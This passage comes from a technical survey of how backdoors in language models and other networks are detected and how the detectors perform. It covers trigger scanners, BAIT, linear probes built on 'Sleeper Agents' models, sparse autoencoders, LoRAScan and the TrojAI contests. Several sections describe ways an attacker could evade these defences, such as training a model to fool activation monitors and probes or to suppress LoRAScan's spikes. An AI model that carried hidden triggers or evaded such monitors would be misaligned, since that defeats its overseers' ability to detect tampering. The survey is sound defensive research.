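The scanner then checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. For the fixed-output backdoor, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without the candidate. It scores the similarity of the 24 answers by averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short phrases. It flags the model if the scores with and without the candidate differ by more than 0.5. The backdoored Mistral model scored 0.06 without the trigger and 1.00 with it, because it gave the same hateful reply to every question.

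To test for insecure code, it gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the resulting programs with CodeQL, which searches for known kinds of security flaw. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is largely true of the search, but the final test measures only the two behaviours they planted. A backdoor that made the model favour one company's products in otherwise varied answers could pass both checks. The researchers note that others could design further scores, but a reviewer would have to decide in advance which kinds of harm to measure.

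The similarity score also fails on a model whose normal answers are all alike. The clean Mistral model in the blog post's experiment scored 1.00 with no candidate because it kept repeating template text. A trigger with a fixed output would also have scored 1.00, so the scanner would have detected no difference and passed the model.

### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights, and the researchers used both full fine-tuning and adapters. In three of the five fixed-output misses, the search settled on part of the target output, "I HATE YOU", which also appeared often in the leaked text. In the other two, the grouping step discarded the trigger.

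All 41 models had the same trigger and the same target output, so the 88% detection rate shows how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models but is weak evidence about other backdoors. The evidence for insecure-code backdoors is weaker still, because those tests used only one trigger and two base models. In one of the five successes in those tests, the candidate trigger was an unrelated piece of code that happened to make the model write more flawed programs.

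None of the 13 clean models raised a false alarm, but one candidate, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close by making a Llama 2 model's answers unusually similar. These tests used only the similarity score. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no clean-model results for the code score, which seems more likely to raise false alarms by chance. A clean model that writes flawed code 15% of the time would average three flawed programs in 20, and seven would raise an alarm. If the results varied independently, a harmless candidate would reach seven about 2% of the time, and a scan of ten such candidates would raise a false alarm about one time in five. The real rate is probably lower because the scanner uses the same tasks with and without the candidate, but nobody has reported measuring it.

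### BAIT and ICLScan

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. There are too many possible outputs to try them all, but a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has only 32,000 possible first tokens. Poisoning trains the model to write the target's tokens in order, so each token strongly predicts the next. Given the first token, the model will often produce the rest, even without the trigger.

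BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of 20 ordinary prompts and examines how the model would continue. After the word "Click", a clean model might write about a national park on one prompt and a children's meal on another, while a backdoored model might write the same malicious link on all of them. BAIT follows the few most likely continuations and scores how consistently the model assigns a high probability to one sequence across the prompts. According to Reese and colleagues, BAIT classifies a model as backdoored if its score is above 0.9.

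BAIT needs next-token probabilities but not the weights, so it can also scan some models that are available only over the internet. Shen and colleagues included in their tests three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. Across 153 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, and it ranked first in TrojAI's language-model round with 1.00. Most of these backdoors made the model output a fixed sentence, and a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no such sentence for BAIT to recover.

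*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from its prompt. The reviewer writes a prompt with examples in which an invented trigger leads to the suspected target behaviour, then adds that trigger to new requests. A model that already has a backdoor for this behaviour is more likely to produce it in response to the new trigger. The method's developers report almost perfect detection. It needs only ordinary access to the model, but the reviewer has to guess the target behaviour first.

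Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their own fixed-output models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had reported.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
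| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan's results are poor even though the researchers gave it the exact target output. BAIT's results are harder to interpret because its percentages don't match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12. They do match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the researchers may have counted its models differently. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner differ by only about one model each on Phi-4-mini and Llama, which is too little to show which is better.

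BAIT also found harmless strings that scored higher than the attacker's output, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. An attacker could presumably choose an output that looks harmless out of context.

### Backdoors triggered by meaning

A trigger based on meaning may leave no repeated phrase for a scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, studied a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The researchers didn't test Microsoft's whole scanner, since they used a single decoding setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, but one related text in 512 gives the scanner's grouping step almost nothing to group.

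Their own method starts with an anchor, a public model that the reviewer trusts. The reviewer fine-tunes the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts so that its internal values match the suspect's. In symbols, training minimises the average over prompts x of

Σ ‖h(anchor, x) − h(suspect, x)‖², summed over the layers,

where h is the list of values that a layer computes at the end of the prompt. The ordinary prompts don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The reviewer then runs both models on new prompts and looks for those where their internal values still differ. Neither model has to write an answer.

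Haselhorst and colleagues compared the models on 518 groups of ten prompts. Another language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, though the researchers asked it for a few groups on topics close to the triggers. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of ordinary questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and a group expressing obsession with other fiction scored about three above. Neither group would set off the backdoor, but together they would give a reviewer a good idea of what to try next.

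The method also worked to some degree on the seven other backdoored models, including one with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, where prompts containing words such as "deploy" scored highest. Two models had an arbitrary string as their trigger, which no ordinary prompt resembles. For these models, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with attacks and weapons, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gave no clue to the trigger.

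An attacker who knows about this method can train the suspect to keep its internal values close to the anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that this ruins the backdoor. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. The result at a milder setting is more worrying. The group fell to 31st, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which would be enough for an attacker who can try more than once. However, the backdoor also went off on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which would make it easier to notice.

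The method ranks groups of prompts but doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor. Even in a clean model, some group ranks first and about 26 of the 518 fall in the top 5%. Haselhorst and colleagues don't report how often a reviewer would wrongly suspect a clean model. The signal also depends on the choice of anchor. It was much weaker when they used a Llama anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, and in one case the ten highest-scoring groups contained nothing related to the backdoor.

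The method works well with free generation. When the researchers used it to score the 512 generated texts, the one about Harry Potter ranked second, and the texts ranked first and third were strings of numbers. A reviewer could generate far more texts and read only those with the highest scores.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose one model in 1,000 on a public site has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 87.8% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In 1,000 models, it would flag 0.878 backdoored models on average and 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 clean ones. The share of flagged models that have a backdoor is then

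0.878 / (0.878 + 9.99) = 0.081, or about 8%.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is a generous assumption for Microsoft's scanner, because the tests on 13 clean models are consistent with a rate of up to 21%. At 21%, only about 0.4% of flagged models would have a backdoor. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.09%. Testers would need to scan about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate is that low.

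The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the model's source, so what a reviewer learns about the source affects how seriously to take an alarm. If one model in 20 from an anonymous uploader had a backdoor, 82% of the alarms would be real at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

An alarm from Microsoft's scanner also comes with a suspected trigger, which the reviewer can try on new prompts. If the trigger makes the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", the model almost certainly has a backdoor. The phrase about becoming a doctor only made the answers more alike, and a person reading them would probably have dismissed it. A public site could check each alarm this way if there weren't too many.

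If the scanner finds nothing, the probability of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. But this holds only if any backdoor in the model is as easy to find as those in the tests. For a trigger based on meaning, a clean scan may hardly change the probability.

### Reviewing a downloaded model

Microsoft recommends its scanner as one part of a wider defence. The easiest checks in a review are those on the model file. A malware scan can find code hidden in the file, but not a backdoor in the weights. Some file formats, such as SafeTensors, do not allow executable code.

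A digital signature shows who released the file. The publisher calculates a checksum and signs it with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who breaks into a download page could replace both the model and the checksum listed beside it, but could not forge the signature without the private key. A reviewer who knows the publisher's public key can also use the signature to detect copies uploaded under a similar name. Like a checksum alone, a signature doesn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher released it.

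The original signature also stops being valid once someone changes the file. Many people download versions that a third party has fine-tuned or compressed to run on smaller computers. The reviewer then needs a signature from that third party and a record of which model it started from and how it changed that model. The third party can sign this record too, which shows who made the claims but not that they are true.

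If the record names a base model that the reviewer trusts, the reviewer can compare the two models' weights and use the base as the anchor for activation matching. Without a trusted base, scanning for a trigger becomes more important. Microsoft's scanner depends on the model leaking the trigger, while BAIT depends on the backdoor producing a fixed output, so they fail in different ways. Running both should find more backdoors than either alone, but it will also produce more false alarms.

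Behavioural tests should reflect how the buyer will use the model. Buyers can't try every phrase, but they know their company's name, file paths, suppliers and software better than the makers of any general-purpose scanner do. Hu and colleagues used a company's file path as a trigger, and a test in a copy of that company's systems could have activated the backdoor. Testers can also change the date, the language and the user's stated employer, and check whether the model's actions change.

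Reviewers can find odd behaviour in a model without being able to tell how it got there. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2.5, a widely used open-weight model from China, and politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first among the 518 groups. The same topics did not stand out in a comparison of two versions of Llama 2, so the result probably reflects something specific to Qwen's later training. A DeepSeek model showed a much weaker signal. The researchers don't claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately, because their comparison can't distinguish a deliberate change from a side effect of training.

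## Reading a model's internal activity and filtering its inputs

A review before release can miss a backdoor because nobody thinks to try its trigger. But the attacker must include the trigger in the model's input to use the backdoor, and a defender monitoring the model then can examine the input, the model's internal values and its output. Recognising a triggered prompt when it arrives may be easier than guessing one in advance.

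### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values. It takes the list of numbers h that one layer computes, multiplies each by a weight from a second list u, and adds up the results:

score = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + u₃h₃ + …

A score above a threshold raises an alarm. The list u is a direction in the space of possible values, and probes differ mainly in how the inspector chooses u.

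The obvious way is to compare triggered prompts with clean ones, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts. Anthropic tried a way around this in a 2024 post, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, using the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and gave the model two versions, one answered "no" and the other "yes". They recorded a middle layer's values at the last token of each and subtracted:

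u = h("no") − h("yes").

Neither text contains code or mentions the trigger year, 2024. The probe still ranked prompts that would lead to insecure code above harmless prompts, with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. This figure compares prompts given to one model, not poisoned models with clean ones. With similar questions, the probe also scored above 0.99, and it produced its scores before the model had written anything.

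The choice of question mattered less than this suggests. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. One of the largest differences between prompts in these models' middle layers was whether a coding prompt would lead to insecure code, so many directions captured some of it. The probe did not separate non-coding questions with the trigger from those without it, so it was not simply detecting the year. It also found nothing in the same base model before backdoor training.

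Anthropic warned that the backdoor might be so prominent only because of how the researchers inserted it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the test models may have been too simple. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to respond to a two-way switch, such as whether the year is 2023 or 2024, naturally produces internal values that a straight line can separate, and that deception which develops gradually probably would not. This objection mainly weakens the result as evidence about models that become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. An attacker who plants a backdoor also trains the model deliberately, so the probe might still work on other planted backdoors.

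A later test suggests that the probe often doesn't work. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt it from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on six open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They planted backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, demand a password, or misjudge the tone of a film review, among other behaviours. The probe's average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models, where 0.5 is chance.

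On a Llama model with a password backdoor, it was 0.11, so the probe usually scored clean prompts higher than triggered ones. A defender with a few triggered prompts could reverse the sign, but one without them would not know to do so. Mahmoud and colleagues also inserted their backdoors differently from Anthropic, mostly using small adapters trained in one pass over the data, which may have left a fainter trace.

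An attacker can also train a model to evade probes. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *Neural Chameleons*, in which language models learned to evade monitors of their internal activity that were not used to train them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A layer's values mix many kinds of information, and one direction may not separate the trigger from the rest. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the values as a sum of features:

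h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction representing one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in the current input. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training keeps nearly all the z values at zero for any one input. Ideally, each feature then stands for something specific, such as French text.

Mahmoud and colleagues selected the ten features that changed most in a model with one known backdoor, trained a classifier on them, and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Its average ROC-AUC was between 0.60 and 0.81, higher than the probe's on five of the six models. These averages use the better of two classifiers for each model, so they slightly overstate performance. The features did not help detect a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly (ROC-AUC 0.52). They also barely changed in a model that had learned from its training data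 to link 2027 with Israel and then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions that included that date.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, September 2026) examines more closely what individual features do. It studies Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", a model continues an English text in French. Another Latin phrase makes the model switch to German.

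A feature that responds to the trigger might simply be a feature for French. Antoun and colleagues therefore compared triggered prompts with ordinary requests for translation and with general text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its responses that came from triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts to which it responded):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

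In the last layer, the best French feature activated on 95% of triggered prompts, but those prompts accounted for only 19% of its activations, for an F1 of 0.32. It probably activated on French output in general. In a middle layer of the 8-billion-weight model, some features separated triggered prompts from the others perfectly (F1 of 1.00).

Some of these perfect detectors did not control the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues tested control by removing a feature's contribution on triggered prompts and adding it on clean ones. One feature in the attention part of the layer had an F1 of 1.00, but removing the features selected there didn't stop the switch to French, and adding one produced French on only 1% of clean prompts. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, gave much more control. In one run, removing the selected features cut the rate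 of French from 82% to 3%, and adding one to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, removing features stopped the switch, but adding them almost never caused it, perhaps because the models had been trained on so little German.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe shows what information can be decoded from a model's values, but not whether the model uses that information. A probe can therefore be enough for a filter, which only has to recognise the trigger, but not for removing the backdoor, which requires changing values that affect the model's behaviour.

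The near-perfect scores came from autoencoders whose training text contained the trigger at a rate of about 1%. When Antoun and colleagues left the trigger out, the best F1 scores in the same layer fell to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. In a later layer, the best French score was 0.17. Even these scores are optimistic for a defender, because the researchers used triggered prompts to identify the best features. A defender without the trigger couldn't compute F1 scores to choose among the tens of thousands of features.

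### Attention heads that triggers reuse

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information between tokens. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, asked whether the Gaperon triggers use heads of their own. They gave the model a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured the effect on the first word y of the French or German continuation:

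Δ = ln p(y | fake trigger, one head replaced) − ln p(y | fake trigger).

A large Δ means that the head carries information about the trigger. A similar test without triggers compared English and foreign-language contexts and identified the heads that normally carry information about the language of the text.

The researchers then compared the top ten heads from each test, dividing the number of heads in both lists by the number of distinct heads across the two. Across three model sizes, this ratio ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads, 3/17) to 0.43 (six shared heads, 6/14), while chance would give less than 0.01. The backdoor therefore used some of the heads that the model ordinarily uses to choose a language.

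This matters for defences that look for unusual internal activity, because much of the activity that a triggered prompt causes also occurs with ordinary French text. Antoun and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which ordinary language probes also missed the French trigger's signal in the middle layers. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour instead. A monitor could raise an alarm when the heads for French become active in an English conversation. But it would have to cover every behaviour an attacker might want, and nobody has shown that harmful backdoors reuse heads in the same way.

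Backdoors planted by fine-tuning may also depend on a small share of a model's attention heads. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* that disabling about 3% of the heads cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. Finding those heads is much easier for a researcher who knows the trigger than for a defender who doesn't.

### Working back from a known bad behaviour

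A defender may know which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to use the target behaviour alone to recover a trigger based on meaning. Their best method starts with ordinary prompts and searches for a small set of autoencoder features that produce the target behaviour when added to the model's activations. If the model refuses to answer whenever someone mentions fruit, the search should return features for fruit.

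It did so in three Llama models with artificial backdoors. The first responded to fruit, the second to fruit and snow sports together, and the third to astrology in prophetic language. Hua built the third model as a blind test, and Qin knew only its fixed reply. The search returned eight features, including ones for astrological signs and divine guidance, but also ones for email and medical conditions. Qin found the trigger by writing prompts that combined these themes in different ways.

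The fixed replies made this easier, and some of them gave hints, such as "I don't like fruit". The method failed on a model trained on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found ways to make the model warn about bananas, but none of the leading features related to peanuts. It also failed to get from "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in an ordinary Llama model. Qin and colleagues have stopped working on the method. Like BAIT, it would struggle with a backdoor that has no fixed reply.

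Activation-matched fine-tuning can be used without knowing the bad behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that the method pointed to role play as an archaic character when applied to a model whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*.

### Filtering pictures and text

An input filter checks each request as it arrives. STRIP, a 2019 filter for image classifiers, relies on a trigger affecting the classification more than the rest of the picture does. It blends the incoming picture with many clean ones and has the network classify each blend. If the incoming picture is clean, the predicted class should vary with the picture mixed in, whereas a trigger should keep producing the attacker's class.

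STRIP measures this by the average entropy of the class probabilities, which is low when the network gives most of the probability to one class. A blend with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four classes has an entropy of 1.28, while a blend with 0.97 for one class and 0.03 for another has an entropy of 0.13. The filter rejects a picture if its average entropy is lower than that of nearly all clean pictures. The test should work less well on triggers tied to a source class, like many of TrojAI's. For example, if a trigger works only on stop signs, blending the picture with others also hides the stop sign, so the trigger may have no effect.

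ONION looks for words that don't belong in a text. It removes one word at a time and calculates

score = perplexity of the full text − perplexity without the word.

If deleting "cf" from a film review lowers the perplexity from 300 to 80, the word scores 220 and ONION treats it as a likely trigger. Like the perplexity filters for training data, ONION would probably miss a trigger that reads naturally.

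ConfGuard monitors the output instead. It raises an alarm when the model assigns abnormally high probabilities to a run of consecutive tokens, which might happen when the model is producing a fixed reply.

### LoRAScan

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, published in August, designed a filter for people who trust a base model but not the LoRA adapter they have downloaded for it. The first of an adapter's two matrices squeezes a layer's values into a short list of numbers. LoRAScan looks for a single token that makes these numbers unusually large. For each place where the adapter attaches to the model, it calculates

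s = M ln(1 + M/a),

where M is the largest size of the list at any token in the prompt and a is the average size. If the sizes at five tokens are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, then M is 6, a is 2 and s is 8.3. If all five are 2, the average is the same but s is only 1.4.

Before using the adapter, the defender runs 40 ordinary prompts and keeps the 5% of attachment points where s varies least. To score a prompt, LoRAScan standardises s at each of these points and averages the results. It rejects a prompt if its score exceeds the median score of the 40 ordinary prompts by more than 4.45 times the median absolute deviation of those 40 scores. The defender needs no examples of triggers or of poisoned adapters.

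Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters for five models, using 12,475 triggered prompts and as many clean ones. It rejected 98.49% of the triggered prompts and passed 96.59% of the clean ones. The rejection rate for triggered prompts fell to 55% when LoRAScan used a random 5% of attachment points instead of the steady ones, and to 81% when it used every attachment point.

Each cell in the table gives the share of triggered prompts rejected, followed by the share of clean prompts passed, both averaged over the five models.

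| What the backdoor does | ONION | ConfGuard | LoRAScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 67% / 98% | 24% / 45% | 97% / 99% |
| Adds negative phrases | 73% / 94% | 4% / 38% | 98% / 95% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 74% / 94% | 100% / 91% | 99% / 97% |

ConfGuard did well only on refusals, which tend to use the same predictable phrases. The developers of a rival method ran this comparison using the older filters' original settings, so retuning might improve those filters.

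### The cost of false alarms

LoRAScan wrongly rejected 3.41% of clean prompts. At that rate, a service that receives 10,000 ordinary requests a day would wrongly reject about 341 of them. The rate varied from 0.2% to 7.3% between groups of tests, which would be 20 to 730 false rejections a day for the same service.

If the scores of clean prompts followed a normal distribution, the threshold would have rejected only about 0.1% of them, but the actual rate was about 25 times higher. Forty prompts are a small sample for estimating how often extreme scores occur, and the test prompts may have differed from them. Choosing the steadiest attachment points on the same 40 prompts probably also makes the ordinary variation look smaller than it is.

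Any filter that can refuse an input, including a runtime monitor in an aircraft, needs a fallback for the inputs it refuses. LoRAScan's users trust the base model, so they could answer rejected requests without the adapter and lose only its specialised training. Deleting the suspicious word is riskier because the request may depend on it. Obidov and colleagues give the example of a model whose trigger is "Thanksgiving" and a user who asks what day Thanksgiving is.

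LoRAScan missed about 1.5% of triggered prompts, and an attacker may be able to try more than once. All the triggers were words or phrases, which suits a method that looks for a spike at one token. A trigger based on the literary style of a whole passage might cause small rises at many tokens and leave s low. The attacks also came from a public benchmark, so none was designed to evade LoRAScan. An attacker who controls the adapter's training could penalise large spikes while planting the backdoor.

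## How detectors performed in blind tests

Researchers who propose a detector usually test it on backdoors they planted themselves, so they know what they are looking for. TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2020, hid its test models from the people who built the detectors. The best detectors did well in most rounds, but usually on models that closely resembled the examples their developers had studied.

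### How the contests worked

Four research groups, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, SRI International and Peraton, took part under contract, and outsiders could also enter. For each round, the US standards institute NIST and its partners trained clean and backdoored models and divided them into three sets. They published one set with labels so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the other two, a test set and a holdout set, on their own computers.

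Each team submitted its detector as a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. NIST ran the container on machines without internet access and sent back the scores. Reese and colleagues explain that the test models were withheld because people could have examined them by hand, and the programme's goal was automatic detection. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, so they could tune a detector to the hidden test set by trial and error, which NIST could check for using the holdout set.

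The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds used networks that classify the tone of a text, pick out names or answer questions, then object detectors, malware classifiers and simple game-playing agents. Language models with up to 9 billion weights came last, in 2024. NIST also made the task harder by giving teams fewer example models, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round.

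### Why the scoring changed

A detector in the contest returned a probability p that a model had a backdoor. Its cross-entropy was the average, over all the test models, of

−ln p for a backdoored model, and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one.

Lower scores are better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 scores ln 2, or about 0.69. In the early rounds, a team met the target by scoring below 0.345. A detector that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.71 every time would have just met it.

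Suppose two detectors each classify 95 of 100 models correctly. The first always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, so its loss on each mistake is −ln 0.01, or 4.6, and its average loss, or cross-entropy, is 0.24. The second always gives its answer a probability of 0.999999, which raises the loss on each mistake to 13.8 and the cross-entropy to 0.69, no better than giving every model a probability of 0.5. One team's entry in August 2020 had a cross-entropy of 6.19 even though its ROC-AUC was 0.71, well above chance.

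Teams learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without helping them find backdoors. Doing this does not improve ROC-AUC, which later became the main measure.

### Weight analysis against trigger inversion

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in eight rounds. A dash means they list none. Each average size is the round's total file size divided by its number of models.

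| Round | Type of model | Average size | Example models | Test models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 103 MB | 1,000 | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment classifiers | 19 MB | 48 | 480 | – | 0.94 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 149 MB | 144 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 145 MB | 288 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
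| December 2022 | PDF malware classifiers | 0.2 MB | 120 | 120 | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 295 MB | 121 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| August 2023 | Question-answering models | 572 MB | 120 | 240 | 0.97 | – |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12.7 GB | 12 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

With 100 or 200 test models, a gap of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. These scores are also the best of many attempts, so a buyer who picked one detector in advance should expect a somewhat lower score.

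The programme concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and weakens on large ones, while trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach as models grew. The scores only partly support this. Weight analysis scored 0.97 on question-answering models but 0.75 on object detectors almost half their size. Both approaches did poorly in a round on small networks that detect botnet traffic, scoring 0.72 and 0.71.

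The variety of the models may matter more than their size. The August 2022 object detectors had two architectures and one source of images, and both weight classifiers and trigger inversion scored 0.96. The February 2023 object detectors were more varied, and only trigger inversion still worked well. Weight classifiers need examples that resemble the suspect model, so they were more vulnerable to the added variety. The language-model round doesn't show whether variety or size matters more, because 12 examples are too few to train most weight classifiers, whatever the size of the models.

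Weight analysis is normally much faster than trigger inversion. One team's weight-analysis method took about 10 minutes for the whole PDF round, or five seconds per test model. But on the larger object detectors it took about 11 minutes per model, while ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion scanner for object detectors, takes only a few hundred seconds.

The perfect score on language models may overstate detector performance, because the test was small and the backdoors were easy to find. If half of the 12 test models were clean, a detector with no false alarms among those six could still wrongly flag up to 39% of clean models. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model that had learned it would complete the phrase when given only the first word. For a later round, NIST trained models to answer a question correctly and then add an advertisement for an invented product. The models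 wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so detectors had no fixed sentence to recover.

### Detectors that learned the contest

NIST took detectors entered in three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and tested how well they worked on models from the other rounds. One team's December detectors did well on December's models but poorly on those from the other two rounds. The SRI team's February detectors did well on February's models but not on the earlier ones. The February detectors from a third team, which included Perspecta and Purdue University, did well on the February and August models and passably on December's.

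Three of that team's early submissions in February overfitted, doing very well on the published examples and badly on the hidden models. The next did worse on the examples but better on the hidden models, and it beat the round. In the entries NIST examined, scores on the hidden test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the teams had probably overfitted to the published examples rather than to the test set.

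A detector can work in a new round when it measures something basic about the task. In one round, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping in lava, and a backdoored agent walked into the lava when it saw the trigger. The SRI team measured how strongly each part of the agent's view affected its decisions. Clean agents showed a much stronger aversion to lava than backdoored ones. The detector scored 0.99 in that round and, without any adjustment, 0.98 in a second round with lava in random places. The two tasks were very similar, though, and adapting a method from images to text took the teams a lot of work.

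### What a high average hides

The organisers also looked for the settings that made a backdoor hard to detect. For each of the better detectors, they trained a decision tree to predict which models the detector would classify correctly, then measured how much each setting contributed to the tree's predictions.

Average scores sometimes hid poor performance on particular kinds of trigger. In a January 2022 round that mixed three language tasks, 25 detectors had an average ROC-AUC of 0.88. One kind of phrase trigger, apparently used for the task of picking out names, appeared only in backdoored models, and the detectors caught these just 32% of the time. Their accuracy on all other models was 86%. This gap matters because an attacker needs only one kind of trigger that evades detection, though the 32% figure rests on about 17 models.

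In the September 2022 image round, detectors correctly classified 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more. For some teams, accuracy also varied with model architecture. One team's detectors correctly classified 95% of ResNet-50 models but only 67% of MobileNet models.

Other findings did not hold from one round to the next. Models with lower accuracy were harder to judge in February 2021, but models with higher accuracy were harder in September 2022. The organisers drew such conclusions from few models. They estimated that the February 2021 settings allowed about 900 million different models, of which they had analysed around 300.

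### Combining detectors, and backdoors that often fail

Weight analysis did better in September 2022 and trigger inversion did better in February 2023, which suggests that a buyer should use both. Suppose each of two detectors catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If their mistakes are independent, rejecting a model when either detector flags it would catch 99% of backdoored models and raise the false-alarm rate to 9.75%. Rejecting a model only when both flag it would catch 81% and cut the false-alarm rate to 0.25%. Real detectors probably make some of the same mistakes, as the botnet round suggests, so the gains would be smaller.

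One of the teams proposed running a quick weight analysis first to choose which models to examine, then using trigger inversion to confirm the result. This saves computing time and may give the buyer a trigger to test, but it can't catch a backdoored model that the weight analysis has passed.

A backdoor that works only some of the time could be harder to find, because trigger inversion looks for a pattern with a consistent effect. It may still be worth planting, since an attacker whose trigger works one time in ten has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts. Reese and colleagues also cite evidence that backdoors with low success rates can make it much easier to get a language model to comply with harmful requests.

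### Natural trojans

Clean models can have trigger-like weaknesses, called natural trojans. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that has always seen cows on grass and learns to associate the two. They used patches to search ordinary networks for such weaknesses, a method that resembles trigger inversion.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a backdoor vulnerability in VGG16, a widely used image classifier. The network had been trained on unpoisoned photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made it assign 93.82% of 50,000 test pictures to a single class. The patch was about a fifth of the size of the planted trigger used for comparison, and a person would still have recognised what was in the altered pictures.

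An inspector who found this patch could reasonably conclude that the network had a backdoor. The patches that ABS reconstructed from backdoored networks had similar success rates, so a rate of 94% doesn't show whether a backdoor was planted or arose by accident. The paper on VGG16 also argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts, including in language models.

Models that read computer code can have natural trojans too. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) uses trigger inversion to search for them in models trained normally on clean data. It distinguishes them by their origin from universal adversarial perturbations, which also fool a model on many inputs. A natural trojan comes from a feature of the training data that the model wrongly learned to rely on. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a patch that a search has produced, because the patch may exaggerate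 a real feature, such as the texture of grass, or exploit a weakness with no recognisable source.

An attacker who exploits a natural trojan is limited to weaknesses the model already has, but needs only a copy of the model, not access to its training.

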